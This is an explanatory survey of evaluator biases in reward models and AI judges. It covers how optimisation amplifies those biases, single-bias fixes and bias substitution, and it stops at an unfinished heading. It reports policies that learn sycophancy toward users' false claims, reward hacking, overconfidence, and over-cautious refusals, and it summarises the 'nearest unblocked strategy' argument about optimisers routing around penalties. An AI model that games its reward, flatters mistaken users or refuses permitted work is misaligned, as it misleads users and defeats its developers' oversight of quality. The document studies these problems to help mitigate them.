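# Finding unknown biases in reward models and AI judges, and what happens when only the known ones are fixed

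## How evaluators become biased, and what it would mean to list their biases

Developers of language models have far more answers to grade than people can read, so they use other models for much of the grading. A *reward model* learns from human or AI preferences to give any answer a numerical score. An *AI judge* is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. The word *evaluator* covers both. The *policy* is the language model that developers train, or whose answers they select, using an evaluator's scores.

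An evaluator's score only approximates an answer's *true reward*, the quality people want from it, and some of the errors are systematic. Many evaluators give a higher score to an answer that is longer or uses more technical terms, even when it is no better. A systematic preference for a feature that does not improve the answer is called an *evaluator bias*. Researchers have named more than a dozen of these biases and proposed fixes for several.

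### From comparisons to scores

The training data for a reward model usually consist of prompts with two answers each, one of which an annotator chose and one of which the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give the standard form. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

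P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The formula turns the one-point gap into a probability of 0.73 that an annotator prefers A. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over thousands of pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down.

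The loss doesn't depend on why annotators chose an answer, so a model can lower the loss by rewarding any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such features in 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which underlies many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. A reward model with no other information about the answers would minimise its loss by giving each feature a bonus equal to the log-odds of these rates, about 0.64 points for lists and 0.18 for jargon.

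Real reward models have much more information to use, but the bonus does not disappear. Bharadwaj and colleagues built *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. The features were length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. On average, the presence of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and at +0.36 with those of a reward model. On the jargon and vagueness pairs, reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. On the list pairs, disagreement was only about 15%, and people liked the list versions too, so part of the apparent formatting bias may be a human preference that the reward models learned correctly.

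An AI judge needs no such training on comparisons. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its prompt as an instruction, a question and the answer or answers to grade. The judge returns a number in the scoring format and a choice in the pairwise format. Its biases come from its general training, and the wording of the instruction can add to them.

### Several scoring rules fit the same preferences

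The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same preference probability, 0.73, as scores of 2 and 1. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't affect how an evaluator ranks answers to a single prompt.

A worse ambiguity is which features determine the score. If the detailed answers in a data set are also the long ones, a rule that rewards detail and a rule that rewards length fit the data equally well. The two rules give different results only on long answers that lack detail, and the data set has few of these. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that even with more comparisons of the same kind, a feature with no bearing on quality can remain indistinguishable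 from one that matters.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models with similar accuracy can disagree. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then trained each copy five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models of the middle size had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, averaging 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

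A reward model can also inherit biases from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate it, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the result means that someone who checked every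 line of the preference data for skews could still miss a bias that came from the base model.

### How selection enlarges a small preference

A slight preference in an evaluator matters mainly because developers optimise against its scores rather than just reading them. The simplest way to do this is *best-of-N*, which samples N answers from the policy and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest.

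Take a policy that agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, and an evaluator that scores every agreeing answer a hair above every correcting one. With a single sample the user gets an agreeing answer 20% of the time. With the best of four it is 59%, and with the best of 16 it is 97%. The size of the advantage plays no part, since best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general formula:

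change in the feature's frequency = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Here g is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if not, U is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than this one, and the covariance is over the original policy's answers. As N grows, U^(N−1) puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring answers, so the features common among those answers matter most.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a similar effect. It changes the policy itself to raise the expected score, with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is its original probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the score and β is the strength of the optimisation. If agreeing answers score one point higher and the answers are otherwise alike, the 20% in the example becomes 40% at β = 1 and 83%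 at β = 3.

The shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the original frequency of the feature, so amplification is weak if the policy almost never writes agreeing answers. Amplification can also be hard to predict from average scores. Agreeing answers may score lower than corrections on average, but strong optimisation can still favour them if a few score extremely high.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more frequent on those prompts and rarer on the others. Optimisation therefore magnifies whatever bias the reward model has on a given prompt, whether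 it favours correcting the user's mistake or endorsing it.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy's evaluator score rises but its true reward does not. Eisenstein and colleagues found instances of this, including assistants that overused formulaic answer formats after training for helpfulness and summarisers that wrote too little after training for factual accuracy.

### Audit data and what a trained policy writes

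Researchers normally check an evaluator on *audit data*, a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. But a policy under training moves towards whatever the evaluator scores highly, and may end up writing answers unlike any in the set. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this shift made their reward models disagree more about how to rank the policy's answers as RLHF proceeded, most of all when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was small.

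Audit scores are still informative. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. But this method, called best-of-N, only picks among answers the starting policy could already write. When the same team used 17 reward models for training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the benchmark distinguished poor reward models from decent ones but did little more. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers produced worse policies than these, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. These experiments measured general quality rather than any particular bias, but a bias test that uses only fixed answers has the same weakness.

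### Name it, test it, fix it

People usually deal with evaluator biases in a repeating cycle. Someone notices a bias and names it, builds a test for it, and changes the evaluator or its scores to reduce reliance on the feature behind the bias. Such a change is a *single-bias fix*. Lamparth and colleagues consider repeated rounds of this unavoidable wherever a reward has to be learned because no program can check the answer.

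Bharadwaj and colleagues carried out the whole cycle for their five features. To teach the reward model to penalize each feature, they added training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain it. Disagreement with human majorities fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and general benchmark scores hardly changed. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, where the reward models had not been more partial than people and the fix overcorrected. These results are good and the side effects are small, but the results are on audit data.

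The CALM framework of Ye and colleagues is a clear example of a list of biases for AI judges, with 12 biases defined in advance. For most of them, a language model changes an answer or the instruction in a way that should not affect the verdict, and the framework measures how often the judge's choice stays the same. The last column gives the range across six judges, all models from 2024 or earlier.

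| Bias in CALM | What sways the judge | Verdicts unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The order of the answers | 57–83% |
| Verbosity | Greater length without greater quality | 88–98% |
| Compassion-fade | The name of a well-known model as author | 84–88% |
| Bandwagon | A claim that most people prefer one answer | 61–79% |
| Distraction | An irrelevant detail | 71–88% |
| Fallacy-oversight | A correct result that hides faulty reasoning | 92–99% |
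| Authority | A citation, even an invented one | 66–87% |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone | 65–80% |
| Diversity | The author's stated identity, such as "female" or "refugee" | 68–91% |
| Chain-of-thought | Whether the judge must reason step by step first | other measure |
| Self-enhancement | The judge's own authorship of the answer | other measure |
| Refinement-aware | Knowledge that the answer is a revision | other measure |

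The percentages need a baseline, because judges sometimes give a different verdict when the same question is repeated. On the data set used to test position, authority and most of the other biases, repeating the question left 86 to 93% of verdicts the same. For GPT-4-Turbo, revealing the authors' names preserved 85.8% of verdicts and repetition alone preserved 85.6%, so the test shows no compassion-fade for that judge. In the sentiment test, repetition preserved at least 97% of verdicts, but changing the tone preserved 80% or fewer for every judge.

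CALM can measure a bias only after someone has thought of it and written instructions for producing it. Bharadwaj and colleagues published their five features eight months after CALM's 12 biases, and only length is on both lists. Their tests included AI judges, one of which, GPT-4o, the CALM team had also tested. The judges chose the sycophantic version of an answer in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The judges also differed widely from people on vagueness. Neither sycophancy nor vagueness was among CALM's 12 biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) starts from the premise that some judge biases may remain undocumented, and corrects a judge's confidence across many groups of comparisons at once, including groups that nobody has specified.

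Can a list of evaluator biases ever be complete? And when developers fix a listed bias, do they remove the harm or move it? Answering one question may not settle the other. An incomplete list might be good enough if the missing biases were too weak for a policy to exploit. Even with a complete list, each fix might lead to *bias substitution*, in which the policy shifts to another irrelevant feature and true reward does not rise.

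### The nearest unblocked strategy

The worry that a fix will only move the harm is older than today's reward models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, described it in the mid-2010s in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website for technical explanations. If an optimiser's criterion ranks X highest and its designers add a penalty meant to exclude X, the new optimum is likely to be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty. In the article's example, an AI has the goal of human happiness. When the programmers penalise its plan to give people heroin, it turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that is on no list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, then to advertising heroin. Each patch works until the system becomes capable enough to find the next option. A later forum post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, adds that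 this happens because the forbidden behaviour probably had a high value under the original criterion, and the patch leaves most of that criterion in place.

Arbital lists conditions under which the problem should recur. The system must be searching for whatever satisfies its criterion. The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the options similar to the blocked one, unlike noughts and crosses, where one can check every square. The designers must also lack an exact definition of what they value, unlike in chess, where the rules define which final positions are wins. Training a policy on an evaluator's scores for open-ended answers meets all these conditions.

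Developers now routinely build systems that maximise something subject to an ad hoc penalty. For example, they train a policy to maximise a reward model's score minus a penalty for each extra word, usually with a second penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The stakes are much lower than those discussed in the article, but one commenter there had doubted that the argument would matter in practice, because nobody was likely to build a system with a design that "looks totally doomed". The argument does not establish how strong the optimisation must be before a substitute appears, or whether the substitute will be as bad as what it replaced. For evaluators, both depend on which other features still raise the score and how often the policy already produces them.

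## Length bias after years of fixes

Length is the best-known evaluator bias, and researchers have been correcting it in training data, reward models and public rankings since at least 2023. If fixing a single bias can eventually eliminate it, length bias should be gone by now.

### Early fixes

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They used PPO to train policies on three data sets: long-form answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange, and multi-turn dialogue. To isolate the effect of length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. Gains within the bins made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% for dialogue and 53% for Stack Exchange. The rest came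 from a shift towards longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On dialogue, the win rate was 64% with the length formula and 63% after ordinary training. The judges may also have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the results, because keeping the longest of eight answers from the starting policy produced even longer dialogue answers that won only 52% of the time.

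The fixes the team tried had serious drawbacks. When they subtracted a length penalty from the reward, training failed to converge on two of the three data sets. On dialogue, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but judges preferred the ordinary policy 56% of the time. The team also balanced the preference data so that annotators' choices no longer favoured long answers. On WebGPT, this took the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On dialogue, the correlation hardly changed.

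In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to isolate the length bias in a second model. They trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters jointly with a much smaller one, and added noise to the smaller model's input to obscure the meaning of the text. They intended the small model to learn the preference for length and the large one to learn everything else. They then discarded the small model.

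Rankings needed fixing as well. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo acts as an AI judge and compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo. When the baseline model competed against its own ordinary answers, an instruction to be concise gave it a win rate of 22.9%, and an instruction to give as much detail as possible gave it 64.3%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

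P(model's answer wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term).

Here σ is the function that turns score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model term captures the difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term captures how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The length term grows with the difference in length but levels off for large differences. Setting it to zero estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. The correction narrowed the baseline model's range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers.

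A developer can game a correction like this by cutting short the answers on which its model does badly. The regression may then attribute the losses to length and cancel them. Dubois and colleagues therefore held the length coefficient down slightly, so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model first.

Human voters respond to style too. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, showed that controlling for length and markdown formatting changed the site's ranking. A later post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji count and emotional tone to the controls. The site, now called Arena, cautioned that the analysis was observational and that unobserved confounders might remain, such as a real link between a positive tone and a good answer.

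### Newer reward models penalise long answers

By 2025, developers of leading reward models were curating their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this had worked in *One Bias After Another*. They used four recent reward models (three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the research institute AllenAI) and a 2023 model built on the language model DeBERTa.

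Their length test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each problem they had three answers: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). A language model wrote the verbose answer by rewriting the concise one with more explanation but the same result. The reward model had to score each correct answer above the incorrect one. A reward model without a length bias should succeed equally often with either correct answer.

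The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise, no better than chance, and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. It had little ability to recognise correct maths but strongly favoured length. The four newer models were biased against length. Their accuracy was 7.5 to 25 points lower when the correct answer was verbose, so they often gave a higher score to a wrong answer of ordinary length. Some penalty is reasonable for spending 477 words on a grade-school problem, but not one large enough to put a wrong answer first. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the curated training data, although they compared finished models and did not train versions with and without the curation.

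The direction of the newer models' length bias depends on the prompts and answers in the test. On RewardBench 2, all four still gave higher scores to longer answers, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47.

Expressions of uncertainty had a larger effect. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers from four question sets. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to the plain version, but on the maths questions one Skywork model did so only 0.7% of the time. This bias interacts with length fixes because hedges add words, and a policy that Lamparth and colleagues trained with a length penalty became overconfident.

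One of the two biases that were new for reward models was answer order. When a question listed four options, a reward model's accuracy depended on the position of the correct one. With the options in running text, the DeBERTa model was more accurate when the correct option came last, and the newer models were generally more accurate when it came first.

The other was a sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. The researchers took 4,800 answers and measured how probable each one was under a given language model, compared with the median of nine others. The higher this relative probability, the more the answer reads like that model's writing. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Across all ten language models, the correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. Some of the Qwen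 correlation may reflect quality, if good answers happen to resemble that model's output.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues also proposed a fix that needs no retraining. A reward model first turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the activations of its final layer. A last component, the reward head, turns these into a score. The fix changes the activations before they reach the reward head:

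1. Collect pairs of answers that differ in the unwanted feature, such as verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions.
2. Average the activations of the verbose answers and subtract the average for the concise ones. Scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p, known as a difference-of-means probe.
3. For any new answer with activations h, calculate p·h, which is how far h extends along that direction, and subtract that part: h_new = h − (p·h)p.
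4. Give h_new to the reward head.

Suppose the activations are just two numbers and p = (0.6, 0.8). A concise answer has activations (1, 3), and its verbose version has (4, 7). If the reward head subtracts the second number from the first, the concise answer scores −2 and the verbose one scores −3. The concise answer's activations extend 3 units along p, and the verbose answer's extend 8. Removing those parts leaves (−0.8, 0.6) for each answer, so both score −1.4.

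The table gives the results on the maths triplets. Each cell has the reward model's accuracy before and after the removal.

| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
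| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The same operation worked whether a model rewarded verbosity or penalised it. The newer models maintained their accuracy on concise answers. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant.

The removal also cut the average penalty for hedged correct answers from 22.6 points to roughly zero, but it weakened some justified preference too. When Skywork-Llama-8B could identify the correct answer to a maths question, it had always scored the direct version above the hedged one. Afterwards it did so 60% of the time. Results for answer order were uneven. The standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's maths accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

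These targeted fixes did little damage elsewhere. Removing several probes at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and no model lost more than two points. The early attempt to balance WebGPT data lost nine points, so this is much better, though it is still only a check on audit data.

The fix worked poorly on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing an agreement direction lowered that rate in most cases, but it also made the models less likely to follow a user's correct suggestion. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, AllenAI-Llama-8B went from following wrong suggestions 50% of the time to 36%, but it also went from following correct ones 83% of the time to 37%. On maths,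 it followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

A further test suggests why. The team trained simple linear classifiers to detect each bias from the activations and scored them by AUC, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The hedging classifiers scored 0.81 to 1.00, but only 0.52 to 0.56 after the team removed a single direction, so that direction evidently held nearly all of the information about hedging. The sycophancy classifiers had to distinguish agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one, and most scored close to chance from the start. If the two kinds of agreement look alike in the activations, removing agreement with wrong claims also removes agreement with right ones.

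Fein and colleagues also class model style as resistant, but the evidence is weaker. The style classifiers scored 0.66 to 0.85 at first and 0.53 to 0.62 after one removal, about as low as the scores for length.

### A correction that passes one test and fails another

The most direct way to correct for length is to plot score against length for many answers, fit a curve and subtract it. Huang and colleagues published a version of this called post-hoc reward calibration. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested it alongside probe removal on the same five reward models. Some of them had helped develop probe removal, so they were comparing their own method with a rival. They also ran the calibration with one standard setting instead of tuning it for each model.

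For each AlpacaEval prompt, a small language model wrote 64 answers. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation between score and length is the one within each prompt. After calibration, that correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, though the average absolute correlation across the pooled answers to all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. On GSM8K, the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

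A made-up example with two prompts and two answers to each shows how this can happen.

| Prompt | Words | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Factual question | 300 | 2 | −1 |
| Essay | 300 | 6 | 3 |
| Essay | 500 | 6 | 1 |

Before the correction, length makes no difference to the score within either prompt. But essays are longer than factual answers and happen to score higher, so the pooled correlation is 0.71. The best-fitting line rises by one point per 100 words, and subtracting that amount from the scores brings the pooled correlation to zero. Within each prompt, however, the correction has created a length bias that wasn't there before. The shorter answer now beats the longer one by two points, so best-of-N will pick it every time.

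The error can also go the other way. If hard problems get long answers and low scores, the fitted curve slopes downwards, and subtracting it raises the scores of long answers. Something like this may have happened on GSM8K, where all five reward models had a positive correlation between length and score within prompts after calibration. On AlpacaEval, four of the five had a negative correlation after calibration.

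Lamparth and colleagues then had each reward model pick the best of the 64 answers. The length-adjusted win rates below compare the answers picked with and without the correction, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | After calibration | After probe removal | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
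| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration made the picks slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two. Probe removal did better overall, with gains for four of the five. On GSM8K, where correctness is easier to check, average accuracy was 62.1% without correction, 61.2% with calibration and 62.8% with probe removal. Nearly all of the gain from probe removal came from the old DeBERTa model. The other four changed by no more than 0.2 points, so removing length bias had almost no practical benefit for current reward models on this task.

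In the most awkward case, the AllenAI model, probe removal brought the correlation between length and score within prompts almost to zero, but the model's picks worsened more than under calibration. Length sometimes carries information about quality, and a fix can discard that information too. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues in which two other length fixes lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

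### Five style biases at once

If fixing one feature at a time causes trouble, one response is to fix several together. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) developed CIRM, a method that targets length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap in wording between prompt and answer. For each feature, they ran 500 benchmark examples through a reward model and looked for neurons whose activation rose or fell with the amount of the feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM sets those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values, as if every answer had a typical amount of each feature.

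The researchers compared CIRM with a plain length penalty and with the calibration method of Huang and colleagues. RM-Bench has an easy part, where the better answer is also the more stylish one, and a hard part, where the better answer is the plainer one. On this benchmark, calibration mostly replaced one bias with its opposite. It raised the accuracy of a reward model named FsfairX from 50% to 80% on the hard part but lowered it from 88% to 60% on the easy part. CIRM avoided this trade-off, but partly because it had little effect. It changed both figures by less than a point, and FsfairX still chose the longer answer about as often as before.

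CIRM had more effect on a smaller reward model, GRM. GRM's top-ranked answer had more exclamation marks than its bottom-ranked one in 68% of pairs before the intervention and 62% after.

The results for trained policies are more encouraging. Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to label pairs of answers, then trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the labels. CIRM improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval over labels from the unmodified reward models in all four combinations, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and the ordinary win rate in three. The CIRM policies performed about as well as those trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The length penalty often produced a better length-controlled win rate than CIRM but reduced the ordinary win rate, in one case from 47% to 40%. An AI judge decided all these comparisons and may share some of the biases in question.

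The experiment also gives a small hint that reducing length bias can increase another bias. Gemma policies trained on GRM's labels averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. The average was 0.66 with the length penalty and 0.62 with calibration, though neither method targets exclamation marks. It was 0.49 with CIRM, which does cover them. The numbers are tiny and the increase did not appear with FsfairX, but one would expect this pattern if suppressing length made another feature more useful to the policy.

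In a test with FsfairX and Llama, leaving out any one of the five features lowered the ordinary win rate, so a longer list helped. But CIRM, like CALM, covers only biases named in advance, and Shinoda and colleagues write that it is unclear how well the method would work beyond these five features.

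## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The extra exclamation marks that Shinoda and colleagues' policies produced were harmless. Lamparth and colleagues found a more serious side effect when they trained a small language model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it got more factual questions wrong and stated slightly higher confidence in its answers.

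### The training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five in the length tests above, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection used for preference training. For each answer, the policy received

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

At λ = 8, an answer loses 8 points for every 100 tokens. The team trained with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value, for a total of 12 runs.

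The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, four in this case.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage. (The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation.)
3. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, called the KL penalty, limits the change.

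PPO needs a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group average instead. This example uses a made-up group to show how a length penalty changes the advantages, and it leaves out the division in step 2.

| Tokens | Reward model's score | Advantage at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 8 | Advantage at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | +2 | −10 | −4 |
| 200 | 9 | +1 | −7 | −1 |
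| 150 | 8 | 0 | −4 | +2 |
| 100 | 5 | −3 | −3 | +3 |

Without the penalty, training favours the longest answer. With it, training favours the shortest, even though that answer has the lowest score.

Each run lasted 600 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.02. Lamparth and colleagues then tested the trained policies and the starting model on new questions, including 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 trivia questions without answer options from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was correct. An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared these answers with the reference answers. To test for sycophancy, the team challenged the model's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

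The table gives averages over four seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across ten confidence bands. The AUC here measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
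| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
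| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

At λ = 8, answers were 17% shorter than without the penalty, and TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower. MMLU accuracy did not change detectably, so the model had not lost its knowledge in general. Sycophancy did not change detectably either, but the starting model already gave up 65% of its correct answers when challenged, which left less room for an increase. At λ = 4, accuracy and confidence changed in the same directions as at λ = 8, but the changes were close to the noise.

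The model became more overconfident mainly because it made more mistakes. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence for the other 4. Recalibration could scale down all the stated probabilities, but the answers would be just as wrong and the AUC would stay at 0.65.

### What the runs without a penalty rule out

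The length penalty, rather than RLHF itself, must have caused the damage. The runs without the penalty (λ = 0) used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, and they left accuracy, confidence and calibration where they had been in the starting model. This comparison matters because Lamparth and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from Hosking and colleagues that RLHF makes a model's answers more assertive.

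How it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation starts from the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues had found. Hedges also make a response longer. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds about nine tokens, so at λ = 8 the length penalty takes off roughly 0.7 points, on top of whatever the reward model deducts for uncertainty. The policy can avoid both deductions by dropping the phrase.

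This is plausible, but the team did not test it directly. They suggest regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence, within prompts and with length held constant, to check whether confidence raised the score. The training prompts also did not generally ask for a numerical probability, so the rise on TriviaQA would have to have carried over from a more confident manner elsewhere. Neither dropping hedges nor sounding surer explains by itself why the model gave wrong answers to questions it had previously got right. The penalty may have damaged something useful directly, with the small rise in confidence as a by-product. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful bias substitution because an untargeted irrelevant feature rose while accuracy fell. The numbers fit that definition, but they don't establish that the rise in confidence caused the drop in accuracy.

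Refusals could also explain some of the accuracy loss. The team did not count them, but thinks this explanation is unlikely. The same AI judge graded all the TriviaQA answers, so a grading error would affect accuracy, calibration error and AUC together.

The results also varied a lot between seeds. The interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is about 11 points either side of the average. Sampling error alone would give about 3 points with 1,000 questions, so most of the interval must come from differences between the four runs.

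This experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can make a model overconfident, but not how often this happens or whether larger models are more or less prone to it. It also provides little evidence about gentler fixes, such as the probe removal in the previous section. Other evidence is scarce, since Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published fixes and found none that had been tested by measuring a trained policy's confidence.

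In the closest thing to a second case, which Lamparth and colleagues summarise, Miao and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using PPO, with a length penalty of the same form but a different reward model. Late in training, the policies' win rate as judged by GPT-4 still declined, and the remaining reward hacking took the form of over-cautious refusals. The problem was again in a feature that the penalty did not target, although over-caution is almost the opposite of overconfidence. Miao and colleagues showed the refusals only through examples and did not compare them with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

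### An example with two features

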